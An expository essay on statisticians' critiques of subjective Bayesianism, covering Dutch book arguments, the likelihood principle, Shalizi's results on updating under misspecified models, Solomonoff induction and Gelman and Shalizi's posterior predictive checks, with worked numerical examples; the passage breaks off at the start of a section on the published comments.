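# Statisticians' critiques of subjective Bayesianism: Gelman, Shalizi and Mayo

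## The Bayesian ideal of reasoning before 2009

Subjective Bayesianism is the theory that a rational person's beliefs come in degrees, that these degrees are probabilities, and that learning means revising them by Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi and the philosopher Deborah Mayo object that people do not learn from data in this way and would learn worse if they tried. Gelman and Shalizi argue that Bayes's rule only shifts belief among hypotheses someone has already written down, so it cannot show that all of them are wrong. Mayo objects that a hypothesis's probability leaves out how hard anyone tried to find the hypothesis false.

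### Bayes's rule

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted so that it lands heads 70% of the time, and a person has no idea which. Before any toss, the person gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. This is the prior. Ten tosses then produce seven heads. The likelihood of each hypothesis is the probability of that result if the hypothesis is true. Seven heads can fall among ten tosses in 120 different orders, so the likelihood is 120 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.117 for the fair coin and 120 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ = 0.267 for the weighted one. To apply Bayes's rule, the person multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the sum of the two products:

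P(weighted | seven heads) = (0.5 × 0.267) / (0.5 × 0.267 + 0.5 × 0.117) ≈ 0.695

The result is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the data. Conditioning means adopting it as the new degree of belief.

A person who thought weighted coins rare and started with a prior of 10% would end at about 20%. In both cases, the result is about 2.3 times as probable with the weighted coin as with the fair coin, and that ratio multiplies the person's starting odds. A subjective Bayesian sees no mistake in either prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) explains that, on this view, people may believe what they see fit as long as their degrees of belief obey the probability axioms.

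Both sides accept Bayes' theorem but disagree about three claims that subjective Bayesians attach to it: that degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms, that learning consists only of conditioning, and that all the evidence in the data lies in the likelihoods. Gelman and Shalizi mainly attack the claim about conditioning, and Mayo the claim about likelihoods.

### Beliefs as probabilities

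Under the axioms of probability, every probability lies between zero and one, a tautology has probability one, and if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

The English philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defended these axioms with an argument about betting, which treats a person's degree of belief in a statement as the price at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. In an example from a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Bayesian epistemology, someone believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its negation to degree 0.51. This person will pay 51 cents for a bet on each, or $1.02 for a pair of bets certain to return exactly $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that loses money whatever happens a Dutch book. Anyone who violates the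 axioms is open to a Dutch book, and a converse theorem shows that people who obey them are not, provided the number of bets is finite.

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage reached a similar conclusion without relying on bookmakers. He proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of axioms, such as ranking all options consistently, acts as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution.

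The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* covers many of the betting argument's weaknesses. A person can refuse to bet. The prices that allow a sure loss also allow a sure gain if the bets run the other way, and the philosopher Alan Hájek used that symmetry to build a mock "Czech book" argument for incoherence. He also showed how to repair the original argument by letting people accept bets they think favourable as well as bets they think fair. A harder problem is that, on the stronger versions of the axioms, every logical truth must have probability one, including those that nobody has yet proved. A person who gives an unproved theorem a 50% chance is open to a Dutch book, yet 50% may be the most sensible response to their evidence. So the axioms fit a reasoner with unlimited logical ability, and a further argument is needed to turn them into advice for people.

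### Learning by conditioning alone

Bayes's theorem relates probabilities that a person holds at one moment. The axioms don't require the owner of the coin to move to 0.695 after the tosses. That requires a separate rule for changing probabilities over time, which the philosopher David Lewis defended with another Dutch book argument. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, includes his argument.

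The coin can show how such a book works. Suppose the person plans to move only to 0.60 if seven heads come up. Before the tosses, a bookmaker who knows the plan sells them a bet for 69 cents that pays $1 if the coin is weighted. The bookmaker will cancel the bet and refund the 69 cents unless exactly seven heads appear. That is a good price by the person's current probabilities. If seven heads do appear, the person values the bet at 60 cents, and the bookmaker buys it back for that, so the person is down nine cents whether or not the coin is weighted. To cover the other outcomes, the bookmaker also sells the person, at a fair price, a side bet that pays five cents if seven heads come up, and the person then loses a little in every case.

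This is a good argument for a fairly narrow conclusion, that a person should plan to condition. The plan has to list in advance the evidence that might arrive. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, points out that the theorems behind such arguments need non-trivial assumptions about which evidence a person might acquire.

It also doesn't help with hypotheses missing from the list. Suppose all seven heads came before the three tails. Most people would wonder whether somebody had swapped the coin. But under both hypotheses, every order of seven heads and three tails is equally probable, so the posterior for the weighted coin is still 0.695. Conditioning cannot make a swap more probable unless the person gave it some probability beforehand.

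In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2011; published in a journal in 2013), Gelman and Shalizi criticise this doctrine. They describe an imaginary Bayesian agent with "conditioning as its sole mechanism of learning and belief revision", and distinguish this agent from the actual scientist who uses it. They call the standard account of Bayesian science "the usual story" and trace it largely to Savage's influence. In this story, science progresses as the posterior probabilities of rival models rise and fall, with one model leading until the data favour another, and anything that does not show up in the posterior is irrelevant. Gelman and Shalizi use Bayesian methods themselves, but they think most of this story is wrong.

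### The likelihood principle

Suppose Ann decides to toss a coin ten times, and Ben decides to toss it until he gets his third tail. Both finish with the same record of seven heads and three tails, with a tail on the last toss. If θ is the coin's chance of heads, the probability of Ann's total is 120 × θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Ben's last toss has to be a tail, which leaves only 36 possible orders, so his probability is 36 × θ⁷(1 − θ)³. When they apply Bayes's rule, the 120 or the 36 appears on both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels, so they reach the same posterior if they started with the same prior.

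Under the likelihood principle, two results carry the same evidence about the hypotheses if their likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. In *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, a chapter of her book on severe testing, Mayo (2018) quotes a version that Savage gave in 1962 and derives the principle from Bayes's theorem, where the constant factor cancels. Anyone who learns only by conditioning, from a prior that does not depend on the experimenter's plan, has to accept the principle.

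Frequentists use "probability" to mean how often things happen. A coin either is fair or is not, so they don't assign a probability to its fairness. They assign probabilities to methods instead. A p-value is the probability, if some hypothesis is true, of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For the hypothesis that the coin is fair, Ann's p-value is the chance of seven or more heads in ten tosses, about 0.17. Ben's is the chance of seven or more heads before the third tail, about 0.09. If both rejected fairness whenever the p-value fell below 0.10, Ben would reject it and Ann would not, even though their tosses were identical.

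This looks absurd to a Bayesian, because the coin behaves the same way whatever the tosser has in mind. Frequentists reply that a method's error probabilities, or how often it would give a mistaken result if repeated, depend on results that could have happened but did not. For example, the rule "call the coin weighted after eight or more heads in ten" wrongly calls a fair coin weighted about 5% of the time and misses a weighted one about 62% of the time. Nobody can work out either figure from one record of tosses without knowing the plan. In *Error Statistics*, Mayo and Spanos (2011) hold that the whole point of probability in inference is to measure how reliably a method detects error, not to express degrees of belief.

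The drawback of the frequentist position is that a p-value of 0.09 does not tell Ben how probable it is that his coin is fair, which may well be what he wanted to know. But a Bayesian who ignores the plan cannot report how often Ben's method misleads people. Mayo later used this point to criticize researchers who keep collecting data until they like the answer.

### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and essayist, brought the Bayesian ideal to a wide audience outside statistics. His essays became core texts of LessWrong, a web forum on human rationality that opened in 2009. He accepts all three claims and adds a fourth about real reasoners, who can rarely do the full calculation.

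Yudkowsky (2008), in *Beautiful Probability*, compares probability theory with thermodynamics. No engine running between two heat reservoirs can be more efficient than a Carnot engine, and this limit applies to real engines even though the Carnot engine is an idealisation, impractical for a car. He argues that any practical method of inference similarly "works to the extent that it approximates the ideal Bayesian calculation". In his examples, linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, matches the best single estimate under bell-shaped errors and a flat prior, and a popular refinement that penalises large coefficients corresponds to using a bell-shaped prior on those coefficients.

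This makes the position harder to attack than the claim that learning is only conditioning. To refute it, a critic has to find something good statisticians do that works but does not approximate conditioning. Observing that they rarely condition on everything they know is not enough, because Yudkowsky already grants that. The regression examples are also less decisive than they look, because people found the methods useful first and identified the priors that would justify them afterwards. Why anyone should have held those priors remains open. In *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008), Yudkowsky goes further and claims that any mind that arrives at true beliefs must be doing something at least vaguely Bayesian, or else it breaks the second law of thermodynamics. That may be true, but such a loose requirement gives a statistician very little help in choosing between two methods.

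Unlike the subjective Bayesians, Yudkowsky says in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem* that priors are true or false like any other answer. If someone thinks 920 women in a sample of 10,000 have breast cancer and the real number is 100, their prior is wrong. This is plainly right for a disease, because doctors can count cases, but it is much less clear what to count when the prior concerns a new theory of gravity.

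In the same essay, Yudkowsky discusses the philosopher Karl Popper's view that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never confirm it, calling it "yet another special case of the Bayesian rules". Suppose an observation has a probability of 0.0001% if a theory is true and 1% if it is false. Seeing it multiplies the odds on the theory by 1/10,000, so someone who was 99% sure of the theory drops to about 1%. A successful prediction is weaker evidence, because rival theories may predict the same thing. Newton's theory of gravity passed many tests, but Einstein's turned out to imply the same successes. On this account, Popper was right that refutation is stronger than confirmation, but evidence can still confirm a theory.

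The derivation is neat, but it depends on the figure of 1%. That figure is the probability of the observation if the theory is false, averaged over every rival theory, including those nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky concedes, when discussing confirmation, that people cannot consider all possible alternatives. His treatment of refutation has the same problem, but it is less serious there because a rough guess will often do when the theory has failed by a factor of thousands. A Popperian who tests a theory against its own predictions does not need the figure.

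Yudkowsky warns in *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, the sequel to his introduction to Bayesian reasoning, that the essay's reasoning is not the consensus of Bayesian researchers.

### Bayesians who checked their models

Some of those researchers had been working differently for decades. In 1980 the British statistician George Box divided the scientist's work into estimation and criticism. Estimation used Bayes's rule and took the model as given. For criticism, Box asked how surprising the actual data were under the model as a whole. If they were surprising enough, the scientist would build another model. In 1984 the American statistician Donald Rubin argued that applied Bayesians should care how their methods perform over repeated use. He also described comparing real data with data simulated from the fitted model, the idea behind what statisticians now call posterior predictive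 checks.

Both men judge a model partly by data that never occurred, which is hard to reconcile with the likelihood principle. A strict Bayesian could fairly answer that the principle applies only once everyone has accepted the model, but would then be conceding that the decision to accept it must rest on something other than the likelihoods inside it.

Gelman and Shalizi name both men among their forerunners and describe the outlook as still a minority view. They report meeting, more than once, Bayesian statisticians who had no interest in whether their models fitted the data. These statisticians thought a Bayesian model was subjective by definition, so nobody could or should test it. Gelman and Shalizi also list as a forerunner the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Yudkowsky calls "the late great Bayesian Master". Jaynes too stressed model checking, so citing him does little to settle the dispute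 between the two camps.

Gelman, who teaches statistics and political science at Columbia University, is a leading Bayesian statistician and co-wrote a standard textbook, *Bayesian Data Analysis*. In a blog post announcing his paper with Shalizi, he traces it to almost twenty years of annoyance at fellow Bayesians who would not check their models. He brought in Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, who seemed to know far more than he did about recent philosophy of science. In 2009, Shalizi had also worked out what Bayesian updating does when every hypothesis is false. Mayo, a philosopher of statistics at Virginia Tech, works in the frequentist tradition, but Gelman and Shalizi regard their model checks as "error probes" of the kind she had been defending since the 1990s.

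## 2009: what updating does when every hypothesis is false

A Bayesian who worries that priors are arbitrary can take some comfort from a theorem that the American mathematician Joseph Doob published in 1949. Doob proved that if a person's prior covers the truth, and the data are rich enough for some method to find it eventually, that person should be certain, before seeing any data, that their posterior will concentrate on the truth. If posteriors from different priors all concentrate there, the choice of prior matters less as data accumulate.

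However, the certainty is only the person's own. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, points out that the cases where learning fails have a prior probability of zero, but the true process usually does too, just as any exact number does on a continuous scale. The true process could therefore be one of the cases where learning fails, and in 1986 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that even very natural priors can fail. Others then proved convergence under stricter conditions on the prior, but most still assumed that the truth was among the hypotheses.

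A person whose list of hypotheses omits the truth feels just as safe as someone whose list includes it. Gelman and Shalizi note that this person still believes Doob's theorem applies and gives zero probability to the data that would mislead them. The two also say they have never seen a social-science model that came close to the complete truth, so for them this is the normal case.

### The closest hypothesis wins

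Suppose a person thinks a coin either is fair or lands heads 70% of the time, when it actually lands heads 65% of the time. If they start at even odds and see 650 heads in 1,000 tosses, they will end with odds of about 2 × 10¹⁷ to one on the 70% coin. They will never arrive at 65%, because it wasn't one of the hypotheses they started with.

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved a general version of this for independent data, such as coin tosses. The posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, a measure of how far a hypothesis's predictions lie from the true distribution. Shalizi extended the result to data in which each observation can depend on the whole past, as in weather records. He measures each hypothesis θ by its divergence rate:

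h(θ) = lim (1/n) E[log(p(x₁, …, xₙ) / f_θ(x₁, …, xₙ))], as n grows without limit

Here p is the true probability of the data, f_θ is their probability under θ, and E is the average over data from the true process. The rate is roughly the average difference, per observation, between the true log-probability of the data and their log-probability under θ. In the coin example, it is about 0.046 for the fair hypothesis and 0.006 for the 70% one.

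After n observations, the likelihood of θ is smaller than the true probability of the data by a factor of about exp(−n h(θ)). Bayes's rule then divides by the average likelihood over all the hypotheses. That average is a sum of terms that all shrink exponentially, so the slowest-shrinking terms soon make up nearly all of it. If h* is the lowest rate available, the average shrinks like exp(−n h*), which gives:

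posterior density at θ ≈ prior density at θ × exp(−n(h(θ) − h*))

The exponent depends only on the difference between a hypothesis and its best rival. A Bayesian whose best hypothesis is terrible can therefore become certain of it just as fast as one whose best hypothesis is true. Shalizi found the result through an analogy with evolution, because Bayes's rule has the same form as an equation for natural selection without mutation. Such selection can spread the fittest type in a population but can't produce new types.

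The formula holds only if each hypothesis's log-likelihood per observation converges in the long run, and if the prior gives very little weight to hypotheses for which it converges slowly. An extreme case is the hypothesis that the data so far will repeat forever. It fits all the data up to now and soon fails, but by then a new hypothesis of the same kind fits all the data again. If the prior gives such hypotheses too much weight, one of them always has the highest posterior probability.

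How small the weight must be depends on h*, and so on the true process, which nobody knows. A prior that meets the conditions for one process can violate them for another, and Shalizi says that nobody can verify them from the prior alone. He calls one condition "frankly annoying" because it is so hard to check. This is a particular problem for subjective Bayesians, because obeying the axioms does not ensure that updating will behave well when the hypotheses are false.

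### Two ways to become certain and wrong

Shalizi gave two small examples in a 2009 blog post, *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises*. In both, half the data come from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean −1 and half from one with mean +1, each with variance 1.

In the two-means example, the Bayesian thinks all the data come from a single curve with variance 1, whose mean is either −1 or +1, and starts by giving each a probability of one half. The prediction for the first observation is exactly right, because averaging the two hypotheses gives the true mixture. Updating then makes the predictions worse. An observation x multiplies the odds on +1 by e^(2x), so once the observations add up to z, the odds are e^(2z). Positive and negative observations are equally likely, so z wanders at random. Each observation has variance 2, so after 100 observations z is typically about 14 away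 from zero. The odds are then about e²⁸, over a trillion to one, in favour of one of the two false hypotheses. Because z keeps crossing zero, the favoured hypothesis keeps switching, at longer and longer intervals. The ordinary average of the data, however, settles on zero, the true mean. Both hypotheses have the same divergence rate here, and Berk had already shown that a posterior can alternate forever between tied hypotheses.

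In the fixed-variance example, the Bayesian allows any mean, with a normal prior around zero, but still assumes that the variance is 1. The divergence rate of a curve with mean m exceeds the lowest rate by m²/2, so the posterior narrows around a mean of zero, which is correct. But the true variance is 2, so the Bayesian ends up certain that an observation will fall more than 3 from zero about once in 370 times, when it happens about once in 44.

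The Bayesian is also too confident about the mean. After 100 observations, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.10, while the sample average varies by about 0.14 from one set of data to another. A 95% posterior interval therefore contains the true mean only about 83% of the time. More generally, according to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), the posterior centres on the closest available parameter, but its intervals contain that parameter less often than they should.

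As Shalizi says, no competent statistician would be fooled for long. Simulating data from the fitted model would expose the wrong variance at once, but this check is not part of conditioning. A Bayesian could fairly blame the prior, which ruled out the right variance. But nothing in the posterior reveals the mistake, and more data only makes the Bayesian more certain.

### False hypotheses that predict well

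Shalizi's paper also contains a result in Bayesians' favor. He measures the gap between a Bayesian's predictions and the best possible ones by squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and proves that under the same conditions this gap is eventually no greater than h*. If some hypotheses come arbitrarily close to the truth, h* is zero and the predictions converge to the best possible ones, even though every hypothesis is false.

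His example is the "even process", a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which every run of 1s between two 0s has an even length. The sequence can contain 0110 but never 010 or 01110. The Bayesian considers every hypothesis in which the next digit depends only on the last k digits, for any finite k, and both digits always have some chance of coming next. All of these are false, because after k ones in a row, someone who remembers only k digits can't tell whether the length of the run so far is odd or even. But a longer memory always helps, so the posterior keeps moving to larger values of k, and the predictions converge on the true probabilities.

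Even so, every hypothesis gives 010 some chance of occurring, so the Bayesian remains certain that it can occur. This does little harm if the aim is to predict the next digit, because the predicted chance of a 0 after 01 shrinks towards zero. It matters much more to a scientist who wants to know what rule produces the sequence. Shalizi cites non-Bayesian methods that find the right rule. A Bayesian could find it too by adding hypotheses with a hidden state that tracks odd and even, but somebody would have to think of those hypotheses first.

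Shalizi concludes that his results partly explain why Bayesian methods succeed so often in practice. A prior makes the early estimates less variable but biases them somewhat, and the data gradually remove the bias. Averaging over several wrong models also helps when they make different mistakes. If one model forecasts 10, another forecasts 14 and the truth is 12, each has a squared error of 4, but their average has none. The two-means example starts with this advantage, but conditioning removes it by putting nearly all the weight on one model.

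### Adding "none of the above"

A natural reply is to add one more hypothesis, "something else", and give it a small prior, so that the list always includes the truth.

*Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) shows why it is unsafe to assume, as many Bayesians have, that such a remainder is too improbable to matter. In its example, an urn holds 10¹⁵ balls, and coin flips have decided which of 26 theories about the urn is true. On theory A, which has a prior of about one half, every ball bears an A except one, which bears a Z. Theory B, with a prior of about one quarter, is the same with B in place of A, and so on down the alphabet. On theory Z, with a prior of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, every ball bears a Z.

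When someone now draws a Z, theory Z becomes almost certain, and the probability of theory A falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The priors of the last three theories add up to only about one in ten million, but a Bayesian who had left those theories out would still give theory A a probability of one half. Fitelson and Thomason conclude that people can ignore improbable theories only if a theory they considered makes the data reasonably probable, or if none of the ignored theories does. They suspect that surprising discoveries in science often meet neither condition.

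The list of hypotheses therefore has to include "something else", which needs a likelihood. In *Non-Bayesianism for Bayesians*, a LessWrong discussion of Gelman and Shalizi's ideas, one commenter objected to the urn example, arguing that any sane reasoner with limited resources would include "something else". The original poster asked how anyone could simulate data from it. The commenter suggested defining it as any urn other than the ones listed. This works for urns, because everyone knows what the other urns contain, but it doesn't help with a theory nobody has thought of.

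In the earlier case of seven heads in a row and then three tails, a person might want "something else" to cover a swapped coin. If they spread its probability evenly over all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses, it fits the data exactly as well as a fair coin and worse than the 70% coin. It fits better only if they make sequences like this one more probable in advance, which requires having already thought of a swap. A rough guess may still be enough when every known theory fits terribly, as in Yudkowsky's account of refutation, but the person then has to decide how bad a fit is bad enough, and the known theories can't settle that.

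### Solomonoff's prior

A more ambitious reply is to leave no hypothesis out. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over everything a computer program could predict. In the usual version, a hypothesis whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of about 2^(−K), so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that a mixture of this kind gives any sequence at least 2^(−K) times the probability that a K-bit hypothesis gives it. The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The hypothesis's total log loss can therefore be at most K bits lower than the mixture's, however long the sequence is and wherever it comes from. If the data come from a computable process, the expected squared errors, summed over all predictions, also stay below about ½ ln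 2 × K. Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, credits this bound to Solomonoff's 1978 work. For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the bound is about 350, so the errors must approach zero.

The bound on squared error assumes that nature is computable. The bound on log loss holds whatever nature is like, but it compares the predictor only with computable rivals. These bounds come close to answering Shalizi about prediction, but nobody can run the predictor.

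Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computer program can do what Solomonoff's predictor is meant to do, which is learn to predict every computable sequence. For any prediction program, one can build a sequence by running the program at each step and then choosing a digit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the program is, yet the program never learns to predict it.

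A program can approximate the predictor with more and more computing time, but Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that there is no general way to compute how close it has come. The prior also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. Defenders reply that different choices eventually lead to the same predictions. They also reply that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022) shows in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these replies conflict, because the approximations do not always converge.

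Every real approximation of an ideal engine is a computer program, and Putnam's argument shows that for any such program there is a pattern it will never learn. A defender can still appeal to Yudkowsky's comparison with the ideal engine, but anyone who actually has to reason will always be missing some hypotheses.

### How rationalist researchers took up the problem

Some researchers close to LessWrong came to a similar view. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, discuss "realizability", the assumption that the prior gives the true environment a nonzero probability. They argue that a reasoner who is part of the world cannot count on this, because a complete model of the world would have to include the reasoner and would not fit inside the reasoner's head.

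Demski and Garrabrant point out that the log-loss guarantee still holds without realizability, but the posterior may oscillate forever, probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may be poor. Shalizi's examples already show several of these problems. Demski and Garrabrant object to the ideal reasoner's size rather than to the impossibility of running it. It has to be much bigger than the world it learns about, so we learn little from it about reasoners that are smaller than their world.

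In August 2020 the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy and a LessWrong user called Diffractor introduced an alternative, infra-Bayesianism. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions, and the reasoner picks the action with the best worst-case result over the set. So a hypothesis can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, someone might be sure that every second digit of a sequence repeats the one before it but have no idea what produces the others. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that AI agents have an advantage when they reason this way.

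This is an improvement, because a partial description has a much better chance of being true than a complete one. The approach still needs at least one hypothesis on the list to be true of what it describes, and planning for the worst case can make a reasoner too cautious. Kusum addresses the same problem differently, by proving that a version of Solomonoff's predictor can learn the repeated digits whatever produces the others, but only with an idealised oracle that answers questions about what programs will output.

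### Learning more slowly

A simpler repair is to make each observation count for less. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; journal version 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen show why this might help. They simulated data in which the right curve is a flat line. About half the points scatter around the line, and the rest all lie at a single spot on it. The Bayesian model wrongly assumes the same amount of scatter everywhere.

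Those easy points caused ordinary updating to fail. The flat line was the closest hypothesis available and had a substantial prior, but as data accumulated, the posterior moved to ever more complicated curves, which predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the scatter equal everywhere, ordinary updating worked very well. They point out that theorems about convergence on the closest hypothesis require stronger conditions when the model is false, and they say further study is needed to find out whether such failures occur in real data.

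Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, usually below one, before applying Bayes's rule. At η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. When η is 0.4, evidence that would ordinarily multiply the odds by 2.3 multiplies them by only about 1.4. They choose η by how well the resulting posteriors predict each new observation in turn. In one run with 100 data points, this gave an η of about 0.4 and restored good predictions.

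In the fixed-variance example, a power of one half doubles the variance of the posterior, which is just enough for its 95% intervals to contain the true mean 95% of the time. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* notes that with several parameters, no single power can in general correct all the intervals. Predictions are harder to correct. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a proof from the same year that, for any fixed power, the predictions converge on those of the single best-fitting hypothesis as data accumulate. A Bayesian who has fixed the variance at 1 will therefore still expect a variance of 1, given enough data.

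## 2010 to 2013: Gelman and Shalizi's case for checking models

To repair that model, somebody has to notice that its variance is wrong. Gelman and Shalizi argue that statisticians learn a great deal when a model visibly fails. They released their paper as a preprint in June 2010, and it appeared in the *British Journal of Mathematical and Statistical Psychology* in 2013 with five comments and a rejoinder. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)*, Gelman recalls that a couple of statistics journals had turned the paper down.

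Gelman and Shalizi argue that good Bayesian practice follows the hypothetico-deductive method, in which people deduce what a hypothesis implies and then test the implications. Applying Bayes's rule is part of the deduction, because the posterior follows mathematically from the model and the data. Testing is a separate step, and if the model fails badly, the statistician changes it. In *popper and jaynes*, Gelman (2013) says he was influenced by an example in Jaynes's book, in which Jaynes derived a model of a die from first principles and then presented data that contradicted it.

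### A prior nobody has to believe

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone (the principal) hires an agent to serve their interests but can't fully monitor what the agent does. Gelman and Shalizi see a similar problem in statistics. The scientist is the principal, and the agent is their imaginary Bayesian, who is certain that one of the hypotheses is exactly true. The scientist doesn't believe that any of them is, and so has to check whether the agent's mistakes are bad enough to spoil the conclusions.

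Gelman and Shalizi argue that the prior can't be the scientist's own belief. Most statisticians think their models are false, so they have zero belief that any of the models they are considering is true, whereas the prior probabilities add up to one. Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as one more assumption of the model, like a bell-shaped distribution for the noise. It is meant to make estimates less sensitive to quirks in the data, and a statistician can test it by looking at what data it implies.

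This frees Gelman and Shalizi from having to match anyone's beliefs, and from Jaynes's search for the one objectively correct prior. But they can no longer rely on the betting arguments for conditioning, which concern a person's degrees of belief and so are no reason to condition on a prior that nobody holds. They have to justify Bayesian methods by the results instead, which they are happy to do.

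### How the check works

A posterior predictive check starts after the statistician has fitted the model. The statistician draws a value of the parameters θ from the posterior, uses it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one, and repeats this perhaps several thousand times. The simulated data sets, written yʳᵉᵖ, come from this distribution:

p(yʳᵉᵖ | y) = ∫ p(yʳᵉᵖ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

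The statistician then picks a test statistic T, some number that summarises a data set, and compares its real value with the simulated ones. Gelman and Shalizi prefer to do this with graphs, but it also gives a p-value:

p = Pr(T(yʳᵉᵖ) > T(y) | y)

A check can only find the kind of fault that its statistic, T, is sensitive to. For example, the earlier model fixes the variance at 1, but 100 observations might have a sample variance of 2. If T is the sample variance, the simulated values centre on 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.14. A value above 2 turns up about 1.4 times in 100 million, so the model is plainly wrong. If T is the sample mean, however, the p-value is about 0.5, because the statistician fitted the mean to these same data and the simulations reproduce it.

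The same method helps somewhat with the swapped coin. Seven heads followed by three tails contain only one switch between heads and tails. In data simulated from the fitted model, one switch or none occurs about 5.5% of the time. That is only a mild warning, but getting it doesn't require a prior or a likelihood for a swap. It does require thinking of counting switches, which is much easier after seeing the data, so the 5.5% is weaker evidence against the model than it looks.

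Gelman and Shalizi think this ability to reject a model without having a replacement ready matches how science works. They point out that by 1900 physicists had enough anomalies, such as the orbit of Mercury, to know that Newtonian physics had serious problems, even though relativity and quantum mechanics did not exist yet.

Critics object that these checks use the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it, and so have too little power to detect faults. The loss of power can be serious. Suppose the prior for a mean is centred on 0, the prior and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, and 100 observations average 5. Box's version of the check, which simulates from the prior rather than the posterior, gives a p-value of about one in three million. But the posterior is centred on about 4.95, so the posterior predictive p-value for the mean is 0.36, which gives no sign of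 a problem.

A defender can say that the bad prior did no harm, because the estimate of 4.95 is fine. I think that is right for this estimate, but it weakens the claim that priors are testable, because a posterior predictive check may miss even a terrible prior once the data have overwhelmed it. Another answer is to test the model on data not used to fit it. In *Comment*, Gelman (2007) called one such check, based on cross-validation, a good idea.

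### Rich states and poor states

Gelman and Shalizi's main example comes from Gelman's research on income and voting in the United States. He and his colleagues began with this model of survey responses:

Pr(Republican vote) = logit⁻¹(aₛ + bx)

Here x is family income, coded in five steps from −2 to 2, and logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. Each state s has its own starting level aₛ, which is high in conservative Utah and low in liberal California. The slope b, the effect of income, is the same in every state.

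When the researchers plotted each state's average responses against the fitted curves, the two didn't match. So they gave each state its own slope, bₛ, and found that the gap between rich and poor voters is much greater in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. This second model also failed after the 2008 election, especially when they wanted separate estimates for ethnic groups. They expanded it again to allow curves that bend, and never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

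Bayes's rule was still essential, because it let them fit models with so many parameters even in states with few respondents. Gelman and Shalizi give a similar example from the redrawing of state legislative districts. A graph showed that its main effect was to reduce partisan bias rather than to help either party, an effect the usual model could not have shown.

A sceptic could say that slopes varying by state were an obvious possibility, and that a Bayesian who had included both voting models from the start would have seen the second become more probable. That may well be true, but Gelman and Shalizi have a separate reason to distrust the calculation this would have required.

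### Why they distrust the probabilities of models

Suppose 100 observations have an average of 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Under the null model, the true mean is exactly zero. Under the alternative, the mean has a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The Bayes factor for the null is the probability of the data under the null divided by their probability under the alternative, averaged over the alternative's prior:

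BF = √(1 + 100τ²) × exp(−2 × 100τ² / (1 + 100τ²))

| τ | Estimate of the mean under the alternative | Bayes factor for the null | Probability of the null, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.200 | 135 | 99.3% |

Changing τ from 1 to 100 hardly affects the estimate, but it turns a near tie into overwhelming support for the null. With τ at 100, the alternative spreads its prior over means in the hundreds, and nearly all of them predict the data terribly, which lowers the alternative's average likelihood. Yet the two-sided p-value is about 0.046, so a conventional test would reject the null. Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

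A subjective Bayesian can reasonably reply that anyone who really sets τ at 100 believes there is a 92% chance that the mean is more than 10 away from zero, so an average of 0.2 should count against that view. But people often pick a wide prior just to limit its influence on the result, which works for estimation. The prior only becomes a strong claim when they compare models.

Gelman and Shalizi would rather build one larger model that contains two competing models than choose between them. For example, some political scientists think voters prefer the party whose positions are closest to their own, and others think voters prefer a party that is on their side of an issue and takes a stronger position. Gelman and Shalizi would fit a model in which voters do some of each. They accept that model probabilities can still help with prediction if people don't take them too seriously.

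### Is checking itself Bayesian?

None of the five comments defended the usual story of Bayesian science, but several disputed what should replace it. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that people must check their models but argues that they can do so within Bayesian reasoning.

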